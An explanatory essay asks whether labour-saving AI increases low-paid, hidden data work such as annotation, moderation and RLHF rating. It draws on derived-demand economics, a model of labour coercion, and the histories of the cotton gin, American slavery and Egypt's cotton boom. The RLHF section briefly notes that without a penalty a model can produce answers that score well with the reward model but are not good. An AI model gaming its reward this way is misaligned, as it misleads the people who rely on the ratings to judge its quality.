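# Can labor-saving AI expand demand for low-paid hidden human work?

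## The people who label, moderate and rate for AI systems

Data work is the human labelling, checking, moderating, writing and rating that companies use to build or run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Most of these systems learn by finding patterns in very large collections of examples, many of which people must first sort, describe or produce. Other people check what the systems do once they are in use. Some data workers work in outsourcing offices and many work at home, and the companies that sell AI products seldom mention them.

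A labour-saving device reduces the human effort needed for one step of production, but the total amount of work can still rise, sometimes in worse jobs than the ones the machine replaced. The notorious example is the cotton gin, which mechanised the removal of seeds from cotton in the 1790s and was followed by an expansion of slavery in the American South. Researchers, companies and unions disagree about whether AI has a comparable effect on data work, partly because they use the same terms to ask different questions.

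### Three tasks

Annotation means attaching labels or judgements to data so that a model can learn from them. Its most familiar form is drawing outlines on images. *AI Is a Lot of Work* (Dzieza, 2023) describes the work of a Nairobi annotator identified as Joe. He marked every vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist in footage for self-driving cars, frame by frame and from every camera angle. A few seconds of footage took him eight hours. In *An AI job boom?* (Yang, 2026), workers in China and Australia describe similar days drawing rectangles around objects, called bounding boxes, in images for drones, cars and vending machines.

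The drawing is simple, but the rules about what to label are complicated. Dzieza signed up as an annotator himself and tried to label clothing in social-media photos, a task whose instructions had grown to 43 printed pages. Annotators had to label shoes but not flippers, and costumes but not armour. They also had to label the reflection of a shirt in a mirror, which most people would leave out. The model receives only pixels, and a reflected shirt can look identical to a real one, so a dataset that labels some shirts and skips others trains it badly. When engineers notice such a gap, they add another rule. Much of the work therefore consists of reading instructions and setting common sense aside.

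Content moderators judge whether posts, images or model outputs break a platform's rules. Suppose a user reports a photograph of an injured man with a caption that could be a threat or news. The post enters a queue, and a moderator compares it with the platform's written policy, then removes it, leaves it up or passes it to someone more senior. Software picks out many of the posts that moderators see, and their decisions can serve as labelled examples for the next version of that software.

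AI products also need people to check them. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) lists annotation, data filtering and real-time moderation as the human labour used to limit harmful outputs. In the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, a freelance journalist describes reviewing AI-generated videos and prompts for Meta, looking for surreal errors, poor clarity and inappropriate content.

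A third task is choosing between two chatbot answers. Raters are people whom a company pays to compare or score a model's answers. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models, Lambert gives the example of two chatbots that each write a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One poem rhymes neatly and ends with an ocean in the fish's heart, while the other is looser and plays on the fish's three-second memory. Neither poem is the correct answer, and the rater has to say which is better. Developers ask for a choice because, as Lambert points out, people can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they could write it themselves.

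Raters sometimes have to make unpleasant choices. Dzieza interviewed Anna, a rater in Texas who spent her working day talking to Sparrow, a Google DeepMind chatbot. Sparrow gave two replies to each message, and she picked one based on accuracy, helpfulness and harmlessness. When both were badly wrong, she still had to pick one and explain her choice in writing.

Researchers define data work differently. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) describes it as generating, classifying, preparing, verifying and annotating data. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) also counts content moderators as data workers, and notes that some people contracted as "customer service representatives" combine annotation, moderation and customer support. This overlap is a good reason to prefer the wider definition, and it means that workforce counts based on job titles may be unreliable.

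### How raters' choices train a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses raters' choices to train a model towards answers that the raters prefer. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text on a web page, which is a different aim from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Closing this gap is part of alignment, which means making an AI model behave as its developers or users intend.

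Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, laid out the steps for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and through Scale AI, a data company. The procedure then ran in this order:

1. Contractors wrote example answers to prompts, and engineers trained an existing model, GPT-3, to imitate them. This set covered about 13,000 prompts.
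2. Contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 separate comparisons of the form "this one beats that one".
3. Engineers used the rankings to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people prefer. It gives every answer a single number.
4. The main model answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a learning algorithm adjusted the main model towards higher scores.

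The arithmetic behind the reward model is short. If it gives answer A the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B), the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If two answers have equal scores, a rater is predicted to be equally likely to prefer either one. A one-point lead means about a 73 per cent chance that the rater prefers the higher-scoring answer, and a two-point lead means about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the raters' actual choices as closely as possible. In the last step, Ouyang and colleagues also added a penalty for moving too far from the model trained on the example answers. Without it, a model can produce answers that score well but are not good.

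RLHF already automates part of the rating. The last step used about 31,000 prompts and no new human labels, because the reward model scored the outputs in place of the raters. Developers can repeat the cycle, though, by collecting new comparisons of the newest model's outputs and training a new reward model on them. How much human work RLHF needs therefore depends on how often developers go back to the raters and how many comparisons they ask for.

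The method also makes a model's behaviour depend on whose preferences are used to train it. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure aligned the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to human values in general.

Developers have since added other kinds of human feedback, including detailed criteria for what counts as good work in a professional field. beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy*, which carries an extract from a 2026 magazine feature, explains why AI companies pay professionals to write these criteria. Software can automatically check whether code runs, so models can improve at programming by trial and error, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement.

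### From developer to vendor to worker

AI developers often buy this labour from vendors, companies that recruit and manage data workers for them. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, written for the Dutch research group SOMO, Silva (2026) searched public records and media reports and found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia use at least 30 vendors between them. The true figure is probably higher, since the search relied on public information.

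Some vendors are outsourcing firms, such as Sama and TELUS Digital, which typically employ or contract workers themselves. Others are crowdwork platforms, which offer tasks online to a large pool of independent contractors and pay by the task or project. Amazon Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005, was one of the first large ones. Dzieza places Scale AI somewhere between the two, since anyone can sign up but workers have to pass exams and training courses and accept monitoring.

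The developer and the vendor sign a contract and agree on instructions for each task. Lambert notes that people outside the lab normally never see these instructions. The vendor then recruits and tests workers, divides the job into small pieces, has other workers review the results, and delivers the finished data. The workers usually don't see the developer's name.

This is largely deliberate. People in the industry told Dzieza that buyers demand strict confidentiality because annotation reveals too much about the systems under development, and leaks are hard to prevent in a workforce this large. One way vendors provide this confidentiality is by recruiting under a separate brand. Many of Joe's fellow annotators knew their employer only as Remotasks and did not know it belonged to Scale AI, and at the time neither company's website mentioned the other. Privacy International's *Humans in the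 AI loop* describes such arrangements as common among data companies.

Code names and non-disclosure agreements also help hide the client's identity from workers. Contractors for Outlier, another Scale AI brand, told reporters for AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* about projects with names like Cabbage Patch and Jellyfish Rubrics, and one said the company strictly forbade them even to discuss their suspicions about the client. Katya, who worked on a project run by the vendor Mercor, heard her managers speak only of "the client", according to 科技迷M (2026), in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*, a Chinese version of the same magazine feature. Even without these rules, many workers would have to guess what their work is for, because the tasks are often too small to show it, as Dzieza told Marketplace's *Teaching AI to think like a human*.

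A few workers do find out, occasionally in unusual ways. Anna learned more from the chatbot Sparrow than from her employer. When she asked Sparrow what its purpose was, it produced a link to DeepMind's website.

### Four questions in one

The question of whether labour-saving AI can expand demand for low-paid hidden human work combines four questions, and a "yes" to one does not settle the others.

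Whether the amount of human work rises can depend on how and when it is measured. A vendor may have many registered workers but few tasks to give them, so headcount may not track hours worked. Spending can rise while hours fall if developers replace many general annotators with a few expensive specialists. Dzieza describes projects that need thousands of annotators for months, then a few hundred, then a dozen specialists, then thousands again.

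*Is the work low-paid?* People who argue about this often have different yardsticks in mind. There are three in common use:

- The local minimum wage. AlgorithmWatch takes this approach when it compares workers' earnings with the legal floor in their own countries. For independent contractors, whom minimum-wage law often does not cover, the floor is only a benchmark. Silva also looks at whether vendors guarantee a living wage, a stricter local test based on what a person needs to live.
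- Local alternatives, meaning what the same person could earn nearby. Anna judged her rating job against a shift at the local discount store.
- Rich-country pay. Privacy International uses this standard when it sets the earnings of Kenyan annotators beside those of Americans who do the same type of work.

Anyone making a claim about pay in this industry has to specify the comparison and which hours are counted. In a hypothetical case, an annotator earns $4 an hour in a country where the legal minimum is $1.50 and a call centre pays $3. The job is not low-paid by either local standard, but it is by the standard of the United States, where the federal minimum is $7.25. If a third of the annotator's time goes on unpaid training and waiting for tasks, the real rate drops to about $2.67, less than the call centre pays.

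This work can be hidden from several groups. Users may not know that people stand behind a product, workers may not know whose product they are working on, and regulators may be unable to trace the chain between them. Silva notes that Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to disclose which annotation services they used. Hidden work can also be well paid, as when a lawyer writes test questions under a non-disclosure agreement.

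Data work could grow simply because more companies are building AI. For automation to be the cause, a machine that takes over some tasks must increase the need for people to do others. Automation can also affect data work by increasing the supply of workers. Katya had lost her content marketing work to ChatGPT before she agreed to train models to do it. Such displacement makes more people available for data work, and may lower its pay, without creating new tasks.

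### Four views

According to the last-mile argument, each advance in automation creates new tasks that only people can do, and companies give these tasks to poorly paid workers out of public view. Others expect AI to take over data work itself, as models label data, check each other and supply AI feedback, which is ratings from a model that replace some human ones. A third group thinks the work will last but is becoming skilled and better paid, because advanced models have little left to learn from people without expertise. A fourth group argues that pay depends on workers' bargaining power and the law, and not on technology at all.

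The last-mile argument and the takeover view contradict each other about the amount of work, and evidence on hours and headcounts could in principle show which is right. The bargaining-power view is compatible with either one, since workers can win better terms as their numbers shrink or lose them as their numbers grow. The claim about rising skill is harder to test, because average pay would rise whether annotators became experts and earned more or vendors replaced them with lawyers.

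## Why automating one step can raise demand for labour at the next

Builders hire plasterers because people buy houses and houses need plastering. Economists call this derived demand, meaning that the demand for each input comes from the demand for the finished product. Marshall's *Principles of Economics* (1890) explains it with the building trades, and with flour mills and ovens, which people want only because they want bread.

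A machine can create work for people it does not replace through derived demand. If the machine makes one step of production cheaper and competition passes the saving on to buyers, the product's price falls and sales grow. People still have to do the remaining step for every extra unit, so more workers are needed there. How many more depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by one per cent.

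### A worked example

Suppose a good takes 10 hours of labour at step A and 10 hours at step B, and its price follows its labour cost. A machine then cuts step A to 1 hour, so the cost of a unit falls from 20 hours' pay to 11. If the elasticity of demand is a constant, e, sales grow by a factor of (20/11)^e. Starting from one unit sold, the hours work out like this:

| | Units sold | Hours at A | Hours at B | Total hours |
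|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machine | 1 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| After, e = 0.5 | 1.35 | 1.3 | 13.5 | 14.8 |
| After, e = 1 | 1.82 | 1.8 | 18.2 | 20 |
| After, e = 2 | 3.31 | 3.3 | 33.1 | 36.4 |

Labour at step B rises at any elasticity above zero, because each unit still takes 10 hours there and buyers want more units. Total labour rises only if the elasticity is greater than 1. Since the price equals the labour cost, total hours equal buyers' spending on the good divided by the hourly wage. At an elasticity of 1 buyers spend as much as before, and at 0.5 they spend less.

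In the row for e = 0.5, work at B grows by a third while the industry as a whole loses a quarter of its hours. Annotation could likewise grow even as jobs are lost overall, so its growth is weak evidence that AI creates work overall.

The example assumes that the machine costs nothing to buy or run, that buyers get the whole saving, and that hourly pay stays the same however many people B needs. It also assumes that each unit needs exactly 10 hours at B, just as each of Marshall's knives needs one blade and one handle. If firms can easily replace the people at B with technology, machines do much of the extra work. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) discusses the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases the total amount used. In its account, the paradox occurs in an occupation only if buyers respond strongly to price and technology cannot easily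 replace the human work.

The saving also has to be large compared with the price. If step A had taken only 2 of the 20 hours and the machine cut it to 12 minutes, the cost would fall to 18.2 hours. At an elasticity of 2, hours at B would rise by about 21 per cent, instead of more than tripling. A tool that speeds up labelling will raise demand for people who check labels only a little if labelling was a small part of the total cost.

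A constant elasticity is probably the least realistic assumption. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, estimated that in the United States elasticity fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton cloth, from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel, and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for cars. His explanation is that people have many possible uses for a product and value some more than others. When cloth is expensive, they buy it for their first set of clothes. As it gets cheaper, they also buy curtains, and eventually they have about as much cloth as they want. Employment in such an industry rises for decades and then falls, even if the technology improves at a steady rate.

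Bessen calls these estimates very rough and warns that markets for AI may not follow the same path. If they do, data work could boom now and still decline later.

### Automating the next step as well

Automating step B as well does not always reduce the work there, at least at first. With A already down to 1 hour a unit and an elasticity of 2, halving the time B takes, from 10 hours a unit to 5, raises total hours at B from 33 to 56. Cutting it to 1 hour raises them to 100. Beyond that point, most of the cost lies in the hour left at A, so further savings at B do less to lower the price, and total hours at B start to fall. They return to 33 when B takes six minutes a unit, and reach zero when a machine does the whole step, whatever the elasticity.

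With an elasticity of 1, by contrast, hours at B fall from 18.2 to 16.7 when the time per unit halves, and to 10 when it drops to one hour.

Complete automation of an occupation has been rare. Bessen looked at 271 occupations in the 1950 US census and found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. He expected AI to automate work only partially for another ten or twenty years, and limited his analysis to that period because AI might later replace many occupations completely.

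*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) found that a step next to one done by AI is more likely to be done by AI too, and that jobs whose automatable steps are scattered use AI less. Checking a model's labels comes right after labelling, so there is some reason to think that AI is likely to take over that work as well.

### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

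The example leaves out jobs that did not exist before the machine. The most widely used framework for including them divides production into tasks, each done by people or machines. *Tasks at Work* (2026) contrasts this with an older approach, in which technology simply makes skilled or unskilled workers more productive.

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) uses the task framework to explain why automation sometimes reduces employment and sometimes doesn't. Machines take over tasks, which reduces the need for labour (the displacement effect). Lower costs raise output, and with it the demand for labour in the tasks that people still do (the productivity effect). New tasks also appear in which people have an advantage over machines (the reinstatement effect).

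The worked example shows the first two effects. At the old level of sales, the machine removes 9 of the 20 hours. Higher sales then add 3.8 hours if the elasticity is 0.5, 9 hours if it is 1, and 25.4 hours if it is 2.

For the third, suppose the machine makes mistakes that take someone 2 hours a unit to correct. The cost rises from 11 to 13. At an elasticity of 1, correction provides 3.1 hours of work that nobody did before, while B gets 15.4 hours instead of 18.2 because the product costs more. The total is still 20. Such correction is less valuable to workers than the new tasks in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, which make labour more productive and always raise demand for it. The last-mile argument depends heavily on new tasks, but much of what it describes looks like correction.

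New tasks have been a large source of employment. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) cites an estimate by Autor and colleagues that about 60 per cent of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. The figure was 74 per cent among professionals. The paper also cites an earlier finding by Lin that new kinds of work cluster in dense places with many skilled workers. These findings fit poorly with the idea that automation mainly creates poor jobs, although an American census would not count workers abroad, such as annotators in Nairobi.

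Reinstatement also does not always keep up with displacement. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of US employment in the three decades before their paper to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. In separate work on industrial robots, which *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) summarises, they found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 per cent. The displacement effect was evidently stronger where those robots were used.

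### Why more demand need not mean better pay

The worked example assumed that employers could hire any number of people for step B at the old rate. If instead only 10 hours of suitable labour exist, the industry can still make only one unit, and buyers will still pay 20 for it. Step A costs 1, which leaves 19 for the 10 hours at step B, so pay at that step nearly doubles. This follows Marshall's rule that the most an employer will offer for one input is the price of the product minus the cost of all the other inputs.

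At an elasticity of 1, the same machine could lead to 82 per cent more work at the old pay or 90 per cent more pay for the old amount of work, depending on how many other people can do the job.

The machine itself adds to that number. At an elasticity of 1, step A loses 8.2 hours of work and step B needs 8.2 more, so the people displaced from A could fill every new job at B. At 0.5, A loses 8.7 hours and B needs only 3.5 more, and the surplus workers will tend to push pay down. Katya made this kind of move from A to B when she switched from content marketing to training models. *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (Autor, 2015) likewise treats changes in labour supply as part of the effect of automation.

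*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models jobs in which tasks depend on one another, and finds that partial automation can raise workers' income by making the remaining bottleneck tasks more valuable. This seems right for a surgeon or a senior engineer, but an employer has little reason to share the extra value with workers whose task thousands of people can learn in a week.

Automating A can also make it harder for workers at B to win higher pay. Marshall noted that a group of workers can win a large rise more easily when their pay is a small part of the product's cost, since buyers barely notice. Before the machine, a 10 per cent rise at B would have added 5 per cent to the price of the good. Afterwards it adds about 9 per cent, because B now accounts for ten of the eleven hours. The people at B become more important to production, but their pay also becomes more noticeable to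 anyone trying to cut costs.

Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) argue in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* that even technology that favours workers may not raise their pay if they cannot bargain for a share of the gains. They add that technology can weaken workers' position, for instance by making them easier to monitor.

Monopsony power is an employer's power to hold pay down because workers have few good alternatives. Suppose a vendor employs ten people at $3 an hour and would have to offer $3.10 to attract an eleventh. If everyone gets the same rate, the eleventh worker costs $3.10 an hour plus an extra 10 cents for each of the other ten, or $4.10. If that worker would bring in $4 an hour, the vendor will not hire them, even though they would work for $3.10. If demand grows and the worker would bring in $5 an hour, the vendor hires them and raises everyone's pay by 10 cents.

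In a competitive market, rival vendors would bid for these workers until their pay was close to $5. Monopsony power weakens this link between the value of work and its pay. Economists have measured this power on online labour platforms too.

### When employers can use force

Employers with monopsony power benefit when workers have poor alternatives, and coercive employers make those alternatives worse. *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) models this coercion in slavery, serfdom and other forced labour. In the model, higher demand for what workers produce can leave them worse off.

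The employer chooses an amount of coercion, g, and at the same time offers a contract with a payment if the work succeeds and a punishment if it fails. Acemoglu and Wolitzky call g "guns", but it also covers hiring guards, seizing identity documents or securing friendly courts. A worker who refuses the contract gets what they could get elsewhere, minus the harm g that the employer can inflict before they escape. A worker who accepts chooses how hard to work, which sets the probability, a, that the work succeeds.

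Coercion saves the employer money because a worker with a worse alternative will accept a smaller payment. Each extra unit of threat cuts the payment for success by one unit. But the employer makes that payment only when the work succeeds, so a threat that cuts it by $1 saves 50 cents on average if the work succeeds half the time, and 90 cents if it succeeds nine times in ten. The employer keeps adding coercion until the last unit costs as much as it saves:

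η × χ′(g) = a

Here χ′(g) is the cost of one more unit of coercion without legal or practical obstacles, and η measures how much those obstacles raise that cost.

A higher product price makes success more valuable. The employer therefore wants more effort, expects to pay out more often, and gains more from any given threat, so coercion increases. Better outside options for workers reduce coercion. They make effort more expensive, so the employer settles for less of it, pays out less often and has less reason to invest in threats. Acemoglu and Wolitzky acknowledge that this result is surprising, because one might expect employers to use more force on people who have somewhere to go.

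Derived demand connects this model to labour-saving machines. In the worked example, the amount left over for B at the old level of sales rose from 10 to 19. If B's workers are free and scarce, they can claim much of that increase. An employer who holds them by force sees only a higher price for what they produce, which is a reason to coerce them more.

The model also helps explain why labour shortages have had opposite effects on forced labour. Serfdom declined in western Europe after the Black Death, but later population declines in eastern Europe came with more forced labour. A shortage of workers raises the price of what they produce and also improves their alternatives, and the effect on forced labour depends on which change is larger. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that eastern serfs had few strong towns to flee to, while western buyers wanted their grain and other farm goods.

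The model assumes that employers do not compete for workers and that the legal order allows them to use force, so it does not apply to every bad job. An annotator who is free to quit but has no better work nearby may face monopsony power, which is a different problem with different remedies. The law enters the model through η. Where slavery was legal, as in the American South when the cotton gin arrived, employers could coerce workers at little expense.

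## The cotton gin and slavery

Short-staple cotton grows well across most of the American South, but its seeds cling to the fibre, and a person working by hand could clean only about a pound a day. Eli Whitney built his version of the cotton gin in Georgia in 1793. Wire teeth on a turning cylinder pulled the fibre through slots too narrow for the seeds. An early hand-turned gin is usually said to have cleaned 50 pounds a day.

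Enslaved people still planted, weeded and picked the cotton. Baptist (2016) points out in *Toward a Political Economy of Slave Labor* that the gin removed one bottleneck but left two others, growing and harvesting the plants, which people did by hand.

In 1811, an enslaved person in the older, Atlantic states picked about 39 pounds of cotton a day, according to Olmstead and Rhode's *Productivity Growth and the Regional Dynamics of Antebellum Southern Development* (2010). About a third of that weight was fibre, so one day's picking yielded about 13 pounds of fibre, which took roughly 13 days to clean by hand and a quarter of a day with a gin.

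The saving looks smaller when the new gin is compared with older machines. Roller gins, which pinch the fibre between two rollers and leave the seeds behind, were centuries old, and American planters already used them. Whitney told his father in 1793 that one man with the new gin could clean ten times as much cotton as with any earlier method. If he was right, one man using the older methods could clean about 5 pounds a day, so a day's picking still took him more than two days to clean.

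### More people in the cotton fields

By the standard estimates, American cotton output rose from about 1.5 million pounds in 1790 to about 35 million in 1800. Olmstead and Rhode find that it then grew sixtyfold by 1860. Baptist gives a hundredfold increase, because he starts from only 20 million pounds around 1805.

The census counted about 700,000 enslaved people in 1790 and nearly 4 million in 1860. This increase can't simply be credited to the cotton gin, because the growth rate hardly changed. The enslaved population grew by about 2.5 per cent a year both in the 1790s, when most enslaved people still worked on other crops, and on average from 1790 to 1860. Congress banned the import of enslaved people from 1808, and most of the growth came from births.

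The gin's effect is easier to see in where enslaved people worked and what they grew. Olmstead and Rhode found that cotton output per enslaved farm worker in the cotton counties rose from 1.04 400-pound bales in 1800 to 4.26 in 1860. If total output rose sixtyfold and output per worker about fourfold, the number of these workers must have risen roughly fifteenfold. The whole enslaved population rose a little more than fourfold over the same years.

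Enslavers made up the difference by switching people from other crops and by forcing them to move. Baptist estimates that they moved one million people to the new cotton lands. One man, Charles Ball, had hoped to buy his freedom in Maryland, but in 1805 a trader bought him and marched him 500 miles to South Carolina with iron chains on his neck and wrists.

Planters were already using gins in 1800, so the gin explains little of the fourfold rise in output per worker afterward. No comparable series covers the years before 1800.

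### Demand, land and law

British spinning mills were buying more and more cotton before Whitney built his gin, mostly from the Caribbean, Brazil and the eastern Mediterranean. The American interior could hardly have supplied them without a faster way to clean short-staple cotton, but cheaper cleaning would soon have produced more fibre than anyone wanted if the mills had not been there to buy it. The gin and British demand each increased the other's effect, so it makes little sense to give each a separate share of the credit.

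New land also helped raise cotton output. The Atlantic states grew 95 per cent of American short-staple cotton in 1810 but less than 24 per cent in 1860. By then most of it came from newer states such as Alabama, Mississippi and Louisiana, on land that the United States had taken from Native American nations. Olmstead and Rhode attribute about half of the national rise in output per worker to this move west, where each worker produced about twice as much. They attribute the other half to gains within each region.

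None of these causes explains why the extra workers were enslaved. According to research that Olmstead and Rhode cite, cotton was at first largely a small farmer's crop in the 1790s. By the 1850s, farms without enslaved workers grew only 5 to 10 per cent of it. Wright (2022), in *Slavery and the Rise of the Nineteenth-Century American Economy*, doubts that the South grew more cotton under slavery than it would have if free family farmers had settled the region.

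The gin raised demand for field labour, and American law let enslavers meet that demand by force. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model predicts more coercion under these conditions. Cotton slavery probably could not have expanded as far and as fast as it did without the gin, but in a country of free farmers the same machine would have created work for them.

### Why picking got faster

Picking limited how much cotton a plantation could grow, and it became much faster. In *Biological Innovation and Productivity Growth in the Antebellum Cotton Economy*, Olmstead and Rhode (2008) used the records of 142 plantations, where overseers weighed each person's cotton every day. They found that the average amount a person picked in a day rose about fourfold between 1801 and 1862.

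They argue that better plants were the main cause. In 1806 Walter Burling, a Mississippi planter, brought seeds back from Mexico City. He shared them with his neighbours, who crossed the plants with local cotton and selected the best over many generations. The new varieties yielded more and were much easier to pick. Breeders developed most of them in the Mississippi Valley, where the soils and climate suited them best.

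Olmstead and Rhode estimate these daily picking rates, in pounds per person:

| | Atlantic states | Newer states |
|---|---|---|
| 1811 | 39 | 42 |
| 1840 | 61 | 111 |
| 1861 | 83 | 126 |

Baptist thinks violence was the main cause. In his account, overseers gave each person a daily quota, weighed the cotton at night and whipped those who fell short. Anyone who exceeded the quota got a higher one. Ball picked 38 pounds on his first day and understood that this was now his minimum. Israel Campbell's enslaver in Mississippi set him a minimum of 100 pounds and threatened him with one lash for every pound he missed.

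About fifty formerly enslaved people described this system, some in nineteenth-century memoirs and others in 1930s interviews. Baptist argues that they had little reason to invent it. White abolitionists generally believed that slave labour was inefficient and did not ask about picking speeds, and many of the later interviewers were white southerners who were unlikely to encourage such stories.

He also has three objections to the explanation based on seeds:

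- The plantation books record what people picked and contain nothing about seeds. Some of the planters who praised the new varieties also sold them.
- British officials took American seeds, gins and even planters to India, but Indian cotton still could not compete with cotton that enslaved people grew.
- Picking rates seem to have stopped rising after slavery ended in 1865, although scientific plant breeding was expanding.

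India is weak evidence, since varieties bred for the Mississippi Valley might do badly there. The end of growth after 1865 is harder to explain by seeds alone, but it may partly reflect free people choosing to work less intensely, which would lower picking rates even if the plants kept improving.

Olmstead and Rhode (2020), in *Slave Productivity in Cotton Picking*, re-examined the question using 755,005 daily records for 7,022 people and concluded that the records raise "severe problems" for Baptist's explanation. The regional pattern seems to fit their explanation better. Overseers used the whip in both regions, yet by 1840, when the newer states had their greatest advantage in seeds, pickers there gathered almost twice as much as those in the older states. Baptist could reply that violence was worse on the frontier, as Ball and others testified, but the difference in violence would have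 to match the difference in picking in both size and timing.

Rising quotas are consistent with both explanations, because overseers would have raised them in either case. Violence can explain a brutal pace in any given year, but it could explain a fourfold rise only if it had kept forcing more out of people for sixty years. Better plants are a more convincing explanation for most of the increase.

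Baptist accepts that seeds played a part, but points out that even if they played the largest part, the work did not get easier when the plants improved. A free farmer with cotton that was easier to pick could have stopped earlier or kept the extra money, but enslaved people could do neither because the overseer expected more.

Faster picking did not reduce the number of people in the fields either. It let planters grow more cotton per worker, and by 1860 the real price of cotton had fallen to a quarter of its 1800 level. Buyers bought so much more cotton that the workforce kept growing. The earlier worked example had the same result at an elasticity of 2, although demand for cotton was also growing for reasons other than its lower price.

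In the 2020 sample, women and children picked most of the cotton in every period after 1809. Before 1840 women picked about 2 per cent more per day than men, and after 1840 they picked 7 to 11 per cent less.

### What slavery changed

*The Economic Geography of American Slavery* (Allen, Chen and Naidu, 2025) models the American economy in 1860 to separate the effects of slavery from those of cotton. The model uses census records of free and enslaved people, along with wages, output and trade costs, for every county. Free workers in the model choose where to live, what work to do and how hard to work, while slaveholders make those choices for enslaved workers in order to profit.

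In the census data, both free and enslaved people were more numerous where land suited cotton, but the pattern was much stronger for enslaved people. Free workers tended to avoid places with malaria, while slaveholders concentrated enslaved workers there. Slaveholders also kept more enslaved people in places far from the free states, where escape was harder. So when cotton became more valuable, slaveholders could send workers to places where free people would have demanded extra pay to live or refused to go.

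Allen and colleagues estimate how much of the value of their work enslaved people received, using records from army forts that hired both free and enslaved workers. For the same job at the same fort, the army paid slaveholders about 18 per cent less than it paid free workers. Allen and colleagues interpret the difference as the cost of the food and shelter that the army gave enslaved workers directly. On this reading, enslaved people received about 18 per cent of the value of their labour, and slaveholders took the rest.

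The model then simulates emancipation in 1860. Farm output falls by 29 per cent in the South and rises by 24 per cent in the North, as freed people leave the fields for other jobs and places. National output rises by 9.1 per cent. Enslaved people would have accepted their work and location voluntarily only if slaveholders had paid them almost thirteen times what they received. The authors consider even this an underestimate of the harm slavery did to them, because it leaves out much of the violence and humiliation.

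The fall in southern farming does not necessarily contradict Wright, because the two comparisons are different. Wright imagines free farmers settling the South from the beginning, while Allen and colleagues simulate freeing the enslaved people already there and letting them leave. The simulations also remove slavery but keep the gin, so they cannot show how much the gin itself contributed. They do suggest that slavery kept far more labour in southern fields than free people would have supplied on the same terms.

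### A cotton boom in Egypt

The American case combines a new machine with rising demand. Demand for Egyptian cotton rose suddenly when the American Civil War cut off southern cotton in 1861. World prices jumped, and by 1865 Egypt had quadrupled its cotton output and exports. Saleh (2024), in *Trade, Slavery, and State Coercion of Labor*, studied how this affected Egyptian workers.

Egypt had two kinds of forced labour. Landholders could buy enslaved people, mostly from Sudan, though few had used them in farming before the boom. The Ottoman-Egyptian elite could also use the state's power to force local people to work on their large estates.

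Saleh compared households in 25 rural districts using samples from the 1848 and 1868 censuses. He measured how much slaveholding changed in districts where cotton grew well and subtracted the change in districts where it grew poorly. This removes the effect of anything that influenced all districts equally. He also accounted for a grain boom during the Crimean War and the building of the Suez Canal. Because he had only one census from before the cotton boom, he could not directly check whether slaveholding had been following similar trends across the districts.

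The number of enslaved people in rural Egypt rose from 39,762 (1 per cent of the rural population) in 1848 to 144,592 (3 per cent) in 1868. The number per household rose by 0.19 more in districts well suited to cotton than in poorly suited ones, a large difference given that the average in 1848 was 0.05. Most of the buyers were village headmen, a rural middle class, who acquired about three more enslaved people per household in the cotton districts than elsewhere. The additional people were mainly males of working age, which suggests they worked in the fields, since most enslaved people in the cities were women in domestic service.

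The elite seem to have met their need for labour by forcing more local people to work. Large estates in the cotton districts gained about 61 more local residents each than estates elsewhere, and hired more soldiers and guards. This is the least certain of the main results, because the sample contains only 29 large estates and the estimate is not significant in a stricter test that Saleh ran.

Wage labour became less common in the cotton districts, even though farmers needed more workers. Saleh argues that the headmen bought enslaved people because the estates had left local workers unavailable for hire. Headmen did buy more enslaved people in the cotton districts where large estates had controlled more labour before the boom.

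Egypt is good evidence that higher demand can expand slavery without a new labour-saving machine. It also supports the view that growing cotton does not require slavery, because Egypt agreed to end slavery in 1877 and its cotton exports kept rising even though prices had fallen.

### The mechanical picker

After slavery ended in the United States in 1865, workers picked cotton by hand for another eighty years. They were hired pickers and sharecroppers, who farmed a landowner's fields in return for part of the crop. Inventors had trouble building a machine that could take the ripe cotton without damaging the plant, because the bolls on one plant open at different times.

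International Harvester finally had a reliable cotton-picking machine in the 1940s. At a demonstration in Mississippi in 1944, it picked about 1,000 pounds an hour, while a good hand picker managed about 20. Machines harvested less than a tenth of American cotton in the late 1940s, about half by 1960 and nearly all by the end of the 1960s.

This time cheaper production did not create more work for hand pickers, because the machine did all the picking. Demand for cotton cloth had also become much less sensitive to price, as Bessen's estimates show, and synthetic fibres were competing with cotton.

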